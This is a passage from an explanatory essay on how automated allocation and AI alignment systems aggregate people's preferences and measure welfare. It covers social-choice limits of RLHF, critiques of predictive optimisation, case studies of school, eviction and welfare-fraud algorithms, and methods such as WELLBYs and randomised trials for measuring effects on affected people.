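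Mistakes help here because people who barely prefer one answer often choose the other, while people with a strong preference rarely do. In Gölz and colleagues' model, a higher $\beta$ means that people choose more reliably. At $\beta=5$, the 60% who slightly prefer direct answers choose them only 62% of the time, while the 40% who strongly prefer caveats almost always choose those, so caveats win overall.

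Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves in the worst case. With one comparison per user and utilities between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This limit is about 1.08 at $\beta=1$, 2.5 at $\beta=5$ and 5 at $\beta=10$. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves it. The method looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. RLHF's distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, roughly twice the limit. It can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when developers keep the trained model close to the original one, as they usually do.

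*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the original model tends to produce. Without that mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. The worst result therefore reflects how developers collect comparisons more than a flaw in RLHF itself, although the lower limit on distortion still applies to every method.

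In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that everyone's list of weights has the same overall size. Someone who barely cares about directness must then care more about something else, and comparisons on other features will reveal it. The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody has stronger preferences overall than anybody else, so the problem of comparing people's welfare remains.

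Even under this assumption, one comparison per person doesn't show how unequal the results will be. Suppose half of users love jokes and the other half hate them just as much. Any comparison between a joking answer and a serious one splits them evenly. If users were instead divided this way over formality, the comparisons would split just as evenly, so the developer can't tell which kind of answer will delight half the users and annoy the rest. With two comparisons from each person, the developer can see that the people who choose one joke also choose the next. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person, or one question about whether the person *strongly* prefers a response, reveal the whole distribution of preferences. A developer who cares about inequality could learn much more by recording which answers came from the same person.

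Another failure can occur even when people agree. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that when rewards must be a weighted sum of features, standard training can rank one response above another even though everyone prefers the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the proof, which uses two nearly identical responses. Ranking them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the total error, so the reward function that fits best overall may get their order wrong. The proof shows that this failure is possible, but not that it is common or large. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats principles as the voters and notes that a response could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward. The paper rules this out in an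 idealised setting where comparisons cover every direction evenly.

### Who answers, and what they can say

Participation gives affected people control only if they are the ones participating. Freedman and colleagues recruited their participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and say that a real exchange would need to involve doctors, policymakers and patients. They add that the right mix isn't obvious, since medical training doesn't help anyone judge how much it matters that a patient has small children. Language models have a similar problem. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites evidence that the opinions they express correlate up to 0.3 points more with those of liberal, educated, Western people than with those of other groups.

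Random selection would fix some of this, and the alternative is often worse. According to Freedman and colleagues, a committee sets the priorities in the US kidney exchange, often in an opaque and ad hoc way. But a random sample of the public would include very few people who need a kidney, and patients on a panel would have a stake in how their own profiles are ranked. Someone must decide how to divide the votes between the public and patients before anyone votes.

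People's answers also depend on how researchers ask for them. Freedman and colleagues gave age as an example of an attribute, and 80 people said that age ought to count. The researchers think the example probably influenced them. Nine people mentioned criminal records, but the researchers suspect that more would have approved of using them if asked directly. Lee and colleagues found that the way people built their models may have shaped the views they expressed.

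Robertson and colleagues found a deeper limit when they interviewed parents and people who help them with enrolment in two neighbouring US school districts. Families take part by submitting a ranked list of schools, which lets them put one school above another but not ask for better schools. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues that such methods may even hold back distributive justice, and calls for more expressive forms of participation.

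Supporters can reply that this is a reason to ask better questions. An institution can let people propose the options, as Freedman and colleagues did with attributes, and test whether different wordings lead to different decisions. One encouraging result from the kidney simulations is that small changes in the scores hardly mattered as long as the order stayed the same. Under Kasy's proposals, a citizens' jury with binding powers could go further and reject the list of options altogether. Lee and colleagues mention software meant to make school start times in Boston fairer. The city never adopted it, after a backlash from people whose needs the designers had overlooked.

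### Being outvoted

A fair vote can still go against the same people every time. Most participants in the kidney survey favoured younger patients, and an exchange that followed their preference would repeatedly put older patients last when breaking ties. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that users who want caveats lose out in the same way when a model learns aggregated preferences.

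One reply is to give people different results. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that uses what a chat service knows about its users to choose responses for them. The method extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This is a good answer for chatbots if someone has put the right groups on the list. It doesn't help with allocating kidneys, because each kidney can go to only one patient.

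The other reply is to exclude some matters from the vote. Freedman and colleagues let public opinion break ties but never reduce the number of transplants. A community could also adopt a limit on individual harm before it votes on anything else. But protecting individuals this way can conflict with what everyone prefers. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, in which a person has a right if their preference alone settles the choice between some pair of options. The theorem shows that a rule can guarantee such rights to at most one person if it accepts all possible preferences and never picks an option when everyone prefers another. A designer who wants to guarantee them to more people must sometimes override a unanimous preference or exclude some preferences from the start.

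Even someone who accepts the voting rule may not have agreed to what it does to them. Hana might think it right to ask everyone about inequality, say truthfully that she doesn't mind it, and still lose half her tutoring because Ivo minds it. She consented to the procedure, but arguably not to the loss. An older patient who never heard of the survey hasn't consented to either.

Defenders can answer that any way of dividing scarce goods leaves someone worse off than another way would, and that a person who had an equal say in the rule has less to complain about than one who had it imposed by a company. This answer is more convincing when people vote before they know whether they will lose. A 30-year-old who votes to put young patients first accepts the risk that the rule may count against them at 70. A 70-year-old who votes against the rule gets no benefit from it, and has the same complaint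 as the patients with a rare disease whose risk the triage model raised. The vote gives the exchange authority to use the rule, but the exchange still owes the 70-year-old a justification.

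## The case against deciding by individual prediction

The first four views disagree about what a system should maximise and who should decide that. The fifth view is that, for many serious decisions, an institution shouldn't sort individuals by their predicted futures at all, even if everyone affected had voted on the objective.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest statement of this view. It defines *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person from the prediction. A college does this if it trains a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. So does the school that fills its places by predicted exam passes. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score doesn't, because it uses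 no machine learning. Nor does a college that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers, because the model copies past judgements instead of predicting an outcome.

Wang and colleagues argue that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show that theirs are legitimate. Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and the public has accepted them on that basis, so an institution whose system lacks these qualities exercises power over people under false pretences. This argument doesn't rely on a full theory of legitimacy.

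### Seven criticisms

Wang and colleagues raise seven problems:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because the family is moving to another city, in which case tutoring won't help. A court that sets a higher bail amount for a risky defendant may make that person more likely to reoffend.
2. The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, as spending differed from illness in the hospital programme. Courts care about crime, but their data record arrests, which also depend on whom the police watch.
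3. The people in the training data differ from the people the model is used on. Developers built one US pretrial tool from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts there detain too many people.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict. One proposal would have used predicted mortality to reallocate hip and knee replacements. Replacing the riskiest 10% of patients would have avoided 10,512 futile operations, but it would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.
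5. Error rates differ between groups, and engineers can't equalise all of them at once.
6. Fair appeals are expensive. People need an explanation, access to their data and someone to review the decision, which uses up much of the money that automation saves.
7. People adapt to the system. US officials considered giving kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life from a transplant. They rejected the idea partly because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting one, which gave people less reason to look after their kidneys.

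The problem with error rates is mathematical. Suppose a model labels defendants high-risk or low-risk. In each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those labelled high-risk reoffend and 20% of those labelled low-risk do, so the labels mean the same thing in both groups. In the first group, the model labels 50 people high-risk and 40 people reoffend. Of the 60 who don't, 20 (33%) are labelled high-risk. In the second group, it labels 25 people high-risk and 30 people reoffend. Of the 70 who don't, 10 (14%) are labelled high-risk. A person who would not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group. Changing the model to equalise these two percentages would make its labels mean different things in the two groups.

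To test their seven criticisms of predictive optimisation, Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples of it. They chose eight that were widely used, made serious decisions and had enough documentation to study. The eight predict pretrial risk, child maltreatment, job performance, school dropout, loan repayment, suicide, medical need and life-insurance risk. They found some evidence of all seven problems in every system. In 34 of the 56 pairings of problem and system, the evidence was partial or came from a closely related system. They attribute this partly to companies' secrecy.

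This is a weaker test than it seems, because Wang and colleagues drew their criticisms from past controversies and then judged the cases themselves, so they were likely to find the problems they were looking for. Their table also doesn't show how much damage each problem does, or whether the officials a system replaced had the same problem. Their evidence about the limits of prediction includes the experiment in which ordinary people matched an algorithm, but Lin and colleagues found that this result didn't carry over to other datasets.

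The practical proposal is easier to defend. Wang and colleagues list 27 questions, two to five for each criticism, and say that developers who can't answer them satisfactorily shouldn't proceed. They would demand less of a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday than of a court. They set a higher standard when a government makes the decision, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity.

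### Reasons, simple rules and lotteries

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook that shares two authors with Wang and colleagues' paper, argues that a predictive model should meet the same requirements as the bureaucracy it replaces. Bureaucracies usually make the serious decisions about credit, jobs or benefits, and they have rules, records and appeals because individual officials' reasoning is hard to inspect and prone to bias. The chapter therefore rejects the common defence that human minds are black boxes too, since this compares the model with a single official instead of the bureaucracy.

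The chapter uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two kinds of arbitrary decision. One is inconsistent, as when a coach picks runners on a whim. Such decisions treat similar people differently and make it hard for them to plan their lives. The other is made without a good reason, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. This is disrespectful to people with a lot at stake.

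An accurate model's decisions often come without a reason that people can understand, plan around or dispute. This is so even though the model seems to avoid both faults, since it applies the same rule to everyone and the rule serves the institution's goal. Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Parents can no longer tell when their child will be able to drive, and teenagers who are refused don't know what to appeal against. Age predicts risk less accurately, but a minimum age of 16 lets families know in advance when a child can apply.

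Wang and colleagues therefore suggest returning to simple categories for some decisions. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, the United States prioritized groups such as health workers and older people instead of ranking individuals by predicted risk of death. Age was a proxy for risk, while health workers got priority partly as a reward for their courage. People could argue about these priorities in public and work out roughly when their turn would come.

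Another option is a partial lottery, which picks at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. A college has a good reason to use one if it can't reliably tell which of its qualified applicants will do best. That makes a partial lottery easier to defend than deciding by coin flip, which the textbook chapter says people wouldn't tolerate from an employer or lender. Wang and colleagues think lotteries may be unsuitable where equal treatment is a stricter requirement, as in setting bail.

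### Better predictions or more places

A separate argument against individual prediction is that the money would do more good elsewhere. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study offices that want to find the people in greatest need. Let $k$ be the share of the population an office can screen, and $R^2$ the share of the variation in outcomes that its model explains. The value of the system, $V(k,R^2)$, is the share of the neediest people it finds. The *prediction-access ratio* compares the gain from screening more people with the gain from predicting better:

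$$\text{PAR}=\frac{V(k+\Delta_k,\,R^2)-V(k,\,R^2)}{V(k,\,R^2+\Delta_{R^2})-V(k,\,R^2)}$$

Suppose 150 of 1,000 jobseekers will be unemployed for a very long time, and an office can interview 150 people. If outcomes and prediction errors both follow a bell curve and $R^2$ is 0.15, the office will find 48 of them. With 100 more interviews it would find 70. With the same 150 interviews and an $R^2$ of 0.25 it would find 58. The extra interviews would therefore find 22 more people and the better predictions 10 more, a ratio of 2.2.

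The office should pay for more interviews if they cost less than 2.2 times as much as the better model. If the interviews cost €20,000 and the model costs €10,000, the office should choose the interviews. If the model costs €8,000 instead, the office should choose the model.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". A small improvement in prediction helps most when the model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and the office has just enough capacity for everyone in need. For $R^2$ from 0.15 to 0.85, they prove that the ratio of the gain from expanding capacity to the gain from improving prediction is at least 1, provided that the group in need makes up between 3% and 50% of the population and capacity is no larger than that group. The ratio becomes very large when capacity is tiny. An office that can see only a few people fills its places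 from the top of the ranking, where nearly everyone is in need, so a better ranking can't add much.

They tested this on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained the model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and evaluated it on people who became unemployed in 2015. Its $R^2$ was 0.15, which is typical of such systems. Screening the 10% of people with the longest predicted unemployment found 28% of those who would be out of work for over a year, and screening 25% found 56%. To find three quarters of them, an office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers, although only 15% become long-term unemployed. As in the theory, increasing screening capacity generally found more of the long-term unemployed than an equal increase in $R^2$, especially when capacity was small.

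A ratio above 1 is less decisive than it sounds, because there is no natural reason to treat 0.1 of $R^2$ and 10 percentage points of capacity as equal steps. An office that screens 15% of jobseekers would need two thirds more interviews to screen 25%, and better data might cost far less. The measure also covers only whether the office finds people, not whether the interview helps them.

### Schools in Wisconsin

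In 2012 Wisconsin introduced a system that predicts whether each pupil in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it rated high-risk.

The evidence that the predictions helped anyone was weaker. The researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk label, who should otherwise be much alike. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, with a confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the system may have had no effect. A randomised trial of similar systems in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no change in suspensions or low grades.

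Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. Dropout in Wisconsin is heavily concentrated, with five schools accounting for 10% of the state's dropouts. Among pupils at the same school, test scores and other individual records add little to predictions of who will graduate. They argue that a state could choose which pupils to help by the characteristics of their schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, and raise graduation at least as much as it would by using individual scores. This would also be cheaper and easier to explain.

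The argument assumes that help works equally well for every pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If help worked only for pupils on the verge of dropping out, individual scores might be worth having. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying their conclusion to places very different from the one they studied, such as New York City. Prediction may also do more when it comes with substantial help. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the whole programme, so the gain can't be credited to prediction alone.

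### The cost of waiting

An institution can often predict better by watching people for longer, but some of them will come to harm in the meantime. Suppose 10 tenants each have a 50% chance of eviction every year and another 90 each have a 5% chance. A charity can permanently protect 10 of these tenants and wants to prevent evictions over the next two years. If it acts now, with a rough model that picks out 6 of the 10 high-risk tenants, it will prevent about 4.9 evictions. If it waits a year and then identifies the remaining high-risk tenants perfectly, it will prevent only about 2.8, because half of the original 10 will already have lost their homes.

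Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, prove that the ranking of people by risk can get worse over time even while the prediction for each person improves. The people at highest risk are the easiest to identify and the first to leave the population, and those who remain are more alike and so harder to rank. In this model, high inequality in risk and a large budget both favour acting early.

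The model assumes that each person's risk stays constant and that people who fail never return, so a particular charity can't use it to decide when to act. In the example, a rough prediction made early was the better choice, so the model is an argument against spending another year on a more accurate prediction, not against prediction itself.

### Knocking on doors in St. Louis

The strongest contrary evidence concerns outreach workers who visit tenants to tell them about help with avoiding eviction. *Who Pays the RENT?* (Mashiat, Fowler and Das, 2025) uses court records and risk scores for 26,770 residential properties in and around St. Louis to compare visiting every property in the worst neighbourhoods with visiting only high-risk properties.

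In one scenario, workers have enough time to cover three whole neighbourhoods in St. Louis County, and each visit lowers the chance of eviction by 30%. The individual plan prevents 67 evictions and the neighbourhood plan prevents 12. The individual plan also did better in almost every other comparison. The exception was in the county, with a small budget, very high travel costs between neighbourhoods, and a rule that workers must visit the riskiest properties first.

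An example shows how the gap can be so large. Suppose each neighbourhood has 100 properties, 10 of them high-risk. A visit costs 1 and travelling to a new neighbourhood costs 3. Covering one whole neighbourhood costs 103 and reaches 10 high-risk properties. Visiting only the high-risk properties costs 13 per neighbourhood, so a budget of 103 reaches 79 of them.

These are simulations, and Mashiat and colleagues assumed the effect of a visit. In an earlier simulation, *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (2024) reported a much smaller advantage, with targeted outreach reaching 8.5% more eviction-prone properties than neighbourhood outreach in the same time. A city therefore shouldn't count on targeted outreach to prevent five times as many evictions.

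Mashiat and colleagues also explain why an earlier mathematical model had favoured targeting whole groups when inequality is high. In that model, planners had to pay to identify individuals but could avoid the best-off members of each group for free. Without predictions, outreach workers can't avoid those people, so they spend most of their time on people who don't need their help. Although St. Louis is among the most segregated cities in the United States, its high-risk properties were also spread over many neighbourhoods.

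### When each finding should hold

Better teaching can benefit everyone in a school, including students who were not at risk, but visiting a tenant who faces no eviction achieves nothing and uses up the worker's time. Targeting a group therefore works best when risk is concentrated in a few groups and the help can reach a whole group at once.

The choice between better predictions and more places in a programme also depends on the objective. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulated cash transfers using a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. A planner can spend money on surveying more households, at $13 each, or on paying more households, at $100 each. The simulation starts from a programme that has surveyed 20% of households and pays 5%.

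If the objective is the number of poor households reached, increasing recipients by a given percentage does far more than increasing surveys by the same percentage, but costs about eight times as much. The larger benefit and higher cost roughly balance, so the planner should expand both together. The result changes if the objective gives more weight to the poorest. The researchers used the alpha-fair formula with $a=3$, applied to household consumption, which makes $100 worth about seven times as much to a household living on $500 a year as to one living on $1,000. Knowing who is poorest then matters much more, and the planner should spend most of the early budget on surveys.

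The 2025 result therefore shows only that more capacity helps more than better prediction when a programme just has to find people below a cutoff and already has a moderately good model. A planner who gives strong priority to the worst-off, or who knows almost nothing about most households, may need better predictions first.

The same 2026 study examined German jobseekers again, using a larger set of records. Most of the benefit of prediction came from data on people's past dealings with the employment agency, and other kinds of data added little. An office with data on those dealings could probably use a simple rule and spend the rest of its budget on caseworkers.

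### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Dutch officials had reason to be careful with prediction after an algorithm introduced in 2013 led them to wrongly accuse 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned. Amsterdam later set out to build a fair system, Smart Check, that would suggest which benefit applications to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told reporters that it had never run code to test whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam did test its model, and revised it when the tests revealed bias.

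The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* describes the pilot, which ran from April to July 2023. The model used 15 pieces of data, including housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, to label each application as worth investigating or not. An employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation, a second employee investigated it, and a third made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model hadn't flagged. The city expected the model to spot problems better than staff did, cause fewer unnecessary investigations, and treat groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

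The pilot didn't confirm this. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained when the city used the model on real applicants, including a bias against women. The city found that the system was still not fair and effective, and abandoned it. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post by Mark, a technology speaker, says the model had at first unfairly targeted migrants and men. If so, the gender bias shifted from men to women, which would fit Wang and colleagues' warning that results in training often don't carry over to use.

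Smart Check is an imperfect test of their thesis, because it picked out applications that resembled past ones that had needed investigation, and didn't forecast anyone's future. It does support their proposal about the burden of proof. The city had to show that the model worked on real applicants before adopting it, and dropped the model when it couldn't show this. But that left staff to decide whom to investigate, and the city's analysis before the pilot had suggested that they treated groups less equally than the model would.

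### Human judgement and simple rules also err

Defenders of prediction argue that human judgement is costly, inconsistent and often biased, as Wang and colleagues accept. The bail study suggests that judges could jail fewer people without increasing crime if they predicted better. New Jersey replaced much of its judges' discretion with algorithmic risk assessments in 2017, and Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. They caution that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from that of wider reforms.

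Simple rules fail too. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, argue that officials who write eligibility rules rarely state their goals precisely or test whether the rules achieve them, and that organised groups can lobby for their own category. Robodebt and an automated assessment for home care both followed fixed rules. The home care assessment asked about foot problems, and the textbook chapter reports that an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee.

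Wang and colleagues answer that officials can test rules too, and that a well-designed formula simple enough to calculate by hand often predicts about as accurately as a complex model. They also accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, would cause serious harm. This seems to require comparing the alternatives in each case, so the presumption against prediction mainly determines who has to make the comparison.

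One compromise is a simpler model, such as the small decision tree that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained in the German study. It uses at most four questions about each jobseeker and fits on a sheet of paper. Its value was only 1–8% lower than the complex model's, and an office could make up the difference by screening somewhat more people. The tree still meets Wang and colleagues' definition of predictive optimisation and still doesn't show whom an interview would help, but a caseworker can explain it to a jobseeker, who can then point out a wrong answer.

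## How effects on affected people are measured

All five views depend on facts about what a system does to people. A planner can't maximise welfare or cap harm without estimating how each option would affect people, and voters can't judge an objective if nobody knows its results. The case against individual prediction also relies on evidence that predictions go wrong. To get these facts, researchers need a measure of how people are doing and a way to tell how much of any change the system caused.

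### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. A *WELLBY* (wellbeing-adjusted life year) is one point on this scale for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), written for officials who compare public projects, values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices. Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, gives the current figure as £15,920 in 2024 prices. In June 2026 the Chancellor told Parliament that a new edition of the Treasury's main appraisal manual had reaffirmed the importance of considering wellbeing, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

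Suppose a faulty hiring system keeps 1,000 people unemployed for a year. Unemployment lowers life satisfaction by about 0.46 points, so the loss is 460 WELLBYs, or £5.98 million. Given uncertainty about both the 0.46 and the price of a WELLBY, the loss could be between £3.8 million and £8.5 million. Lost wages are additional, because the 0.46 estimate holds income constant.

The £13,000 value for one point of life satisfaction is halfway between two estimates. The lower one starts from the Treasury's value of £70,158 for a QALY. People without health problems average about 8 on the satisfaction scale, and the Treasury assumes that a life at 1 is as bad as death. A QALY therefore covers 7 points, worth about £10,000 each. The higher estimate uses the link between satisfaction and income. At average earnings of £30,673, an extra 1% (£307) goes with about 0.0196 more points, which makes one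 point worth about £15,600.

The lower estimate assumes that the point at which life is as bad as death is 1. A small UK study put this point at about 2, which would raise the estimate by 17%.

Officials multiply every change by the same £13,000, whoever experiences it. This avoids giving more weight to people who can pay more, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis does. But it treats 20 people who each lose a tenth of a point as equal to one person who loses two points. For large changes, the Treasury offers another formula as a check. This formula puts the compensation for a two-point loss lasting a year at about £54,000 for someone on average earnings, compared with £26,000 at the standard price. An institution that uses only the standard price may therefore undervalue severe harm.

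The British public seems to want gains for the least satisfied to count for more. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 people how important it is to raise someone's satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. Relative to 100 for a rise from 2 to 3, the median answer for a rise from 9 to 10 was 49. This corresponds to an $a$ of 0.48 in the alpha-fair family. If the utilities of Eva, Femi and Gus were satisfaction scores, a planner with this $a$ would narrowly choose policy A, which leaves Gus at 1. The choice switches to B at an $a$ of about 0.58.

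However, the answer depends on who responds and how researchers ask. Respondents who said the questions made complete sense had an $a$ of 0.61, which favours B, while those who said the questions made no sense showed no aversion to inequality. A survey that offered 300 people gambles between satisfaction levels found a much stronger preference for helping the least satisfied. So public opinion supports giving extra weight to the worst-off people, but it doesn't settle a choice as close as the one between A and B.

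Averaging satisfaction scores assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Suppose a system raises one person from 5 to 7 and lowers another from 3 to 2. Their average rises by half a point. But if the step between 2 and 3 is three times as large as the other steps, the loss is larger than the gain.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found in experiments that most people space the points on a satisfaction scale almost evenly. They also recalculated more than 40,000 published estimates under different spacings. About 25% of the wellbeing results from leading economics journals changed sign under some plausible spacing. Precise estimates and results from natural experiments were less likely to change sign. Comparisons of size, such as how much income would make up for unemployment, varied much more than signs did. A developer can therefore put more trust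 in a finding that a system lowers satisfaction than in an exact estimate, in pounds, of how much money would make up for the loss.

According to *The econometrics of happiness* (2018), a significant group of respondents use only certain "focal" values on the satisfaction scale, which probably distorts estimates of how education affects satisfaction. The paper links this to numeracy. A tutoring programme could therefore change students' satisfaction scores partly by changing how they answer the question.

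### Moods, preferences and circumstances

Hedonists would prefer to ask about feelings, such as how happy people were yesterday or how often they felt calm in the past two weeks. Such questions suit a system that annoys people for ten minutes a day, because people may not think of that annoyance when they judge their lives as a whole. The questions are probably less suited to a harm such as a lost diploma, whose main effects on mood may come years later.

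Desire theorists would rather use people's own priorities to measure well-being. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, point out that an optimist will report higher life satisfaction than a pessimist in the same circumstances. They describe *equivalent income*, which avoids this problem. It is the income that, combined with some reference condition such as perfect health, a person would find just as good as their actual situation.

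For example, Jo and Kit both earn £30,000 and have the same bad back. Jo would give up £12,000 a year to be in perfect health, and Kit would give up £4,000. Subtracting these amounts from their earnings gives equivalent incomes of £18,000 for Jo and £26,000 for Kit. Jo therefore counts as worse off, regardless of how happy Jo feels, and an insurer's system that delays treatment for both of them harms Jo more.

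Someone still has to choose the reference condition, and people have to answer unfamiliar questions about what they would give up. Adler and Decancq also accept that preferences based on false information need correcting first, so an analyst must decide what a better-informed person would want, which restores some of the discretion the method was supposed to remove.

The choice of measure can change who counts as worst off, and so whom a planner helps by targeting the worst-off tenth. Adler and Decancq describe a study of about 20,000 Germans that compared equivalent income with another preference-based measure. The people in the worst-off tenth under one of these measures resembled those under the other more than they resembled the worst-off tenth by income or life satisfaction.

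Institutions can also record concrete outcomes such as health, income or eviction. These measures don't depend on how people use a rating scale, and they show large, specific harms more clearly than average survey scores do. If a system causes 1 person in 1,000 to lose their home, and each of them loses two points of life satisfaction, the average falls by only 0.002 points. No survey would detect a change that small, but court records might show the evictions.

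Adler and Decancq note that separate indicators for each outcome don't show how losses overlap. If a system leaves 5% of people in debt and 5% in worse health, it might have harmed 10% of people in one way each or 5% in both ways. Someone who cares about the worst-off would find the second result much worse. To find out which happened, an institution has to link each person's records, which also means holding more private data.

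### Working out what the system caused

According to HM Treasury, between a third and a half of the variation in people's wellbeing is fixed, presumably by genes. Comparing people who use a system with people who don't will therefore mostly show differences that already existed between them, rather than the system's effects. A randomised trial solves this by assigning people to the system at random.

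Random assignment also helps when people use the satisfaction scale differently, because it makes optimists about equally common in both groups. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) studies what researchers can learn despite such differences, provided the differences are unrelated to the treatment. A trial ensures this at the start, but the system could still change how people use the scale. For example, users who see richer people in their feeds every day may start to rate the same life 6 instead of 7.

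*Dependent Variables* describes the measurement plan for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a trial of alternative social media feeds. The organisers planned to survey participants at the start, after two months and after four months. The questions would include the WHO-5, five statements about recent mood, energy and interest. Only half the people in each group would also get short questions inside their feeds, so that researchers could check whether the questions themselves changed the answers. The organisers would register their predictions for the main outcomes in advance and correct for testing many outcomes. Without a correction, testing 20 outcomes at the usual 5% level will produce one false effect on average if the system has no effect.

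Small effects on each person can add up to a large total, but detecting them takes large trials. A system that lowers life satisfaction by 0.05 points across 100 million users causes a loss of 5 million WELLBYs a year, worth £65 billion at the Treasury's value per WELLBY. If satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 2, a trial needs about 25,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

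Where an institution can't randomise individuals, it can introduce the system in some places before others. Suppose a city gives housing officers an eviction-risk tool in half its districts in January and in the rest in July. By spring, evictions have fallen from 40 to 30 per 1,000 tenants in the first districts, and from 50 to 45 in the others. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, or 5 fewer evictions per 1,000 tenants. This assumes that evictions would have fallen equally everywhere without the tool. If the city started with districts where evictions were already falling faster, it will overestimate the tool's effect. It can avoid this by choosing the order at random. From July on, every district has the tool, so the city can't use the comparison to measure longer-term effects.

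Researchers can also compare people just above and just below a score threshold, as Perdomo and colleagues did with Wisconsin's high-risk label. This shows only what a programme does for people near the threshold. The sickest patients in the hospital programme, for example, may gain much more or much less. The comparison also leaves out anything the system does to everybody. If a benefits agency makes all recipients prove their past income and investigates those with high scores, comparing recipients near the threshold shows the effect of the investigation but not of the demand for proof.

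An average can hide large differences between groups, so researchers also estimate effects separately for each group, which leaves smaller samples. If 5% of participants have a disability, the estimate for them is about 4.5 times as uncertain as the estimate for everyone, and matching the precision of the overall estimate would take a trial 20 times as large. Testing many groups requires the same correction as testing many outcomes. Even a precise average for a small group doesn't show what fraction of its members were negatively affected, for the reasons given in the section on limiting harm.

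### Spillovers, drop-out and non-users

A trial that compares people who have the system with people who don't can mislead if the system affects both groups. Suppose 200 jobseekers compete for 100 vacancies, and half of them get an AI tool that improves their applications. In the trial, 60 of the 100 people with the tool find a job, compared with 40 of the 100 without it. This difference of 20 percentage points doesn't mean that the tool raised total employment, because there are still only 100 jobs. The people with the tool gained at the expense of the others. If all 200 had the tool, 100 would find a job, the same number as if none of them had it.

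Spillovers can hide an effect. If a new social media feed makes its users post fewer insults, their friends in the comparison group will see fewer insults too, and the difference between the groups will understate the feed's effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomly assigning whole towns or networks of friends instead of individuals. That usually requires far more people, because those in the same town or network tend to have similar outcomes.

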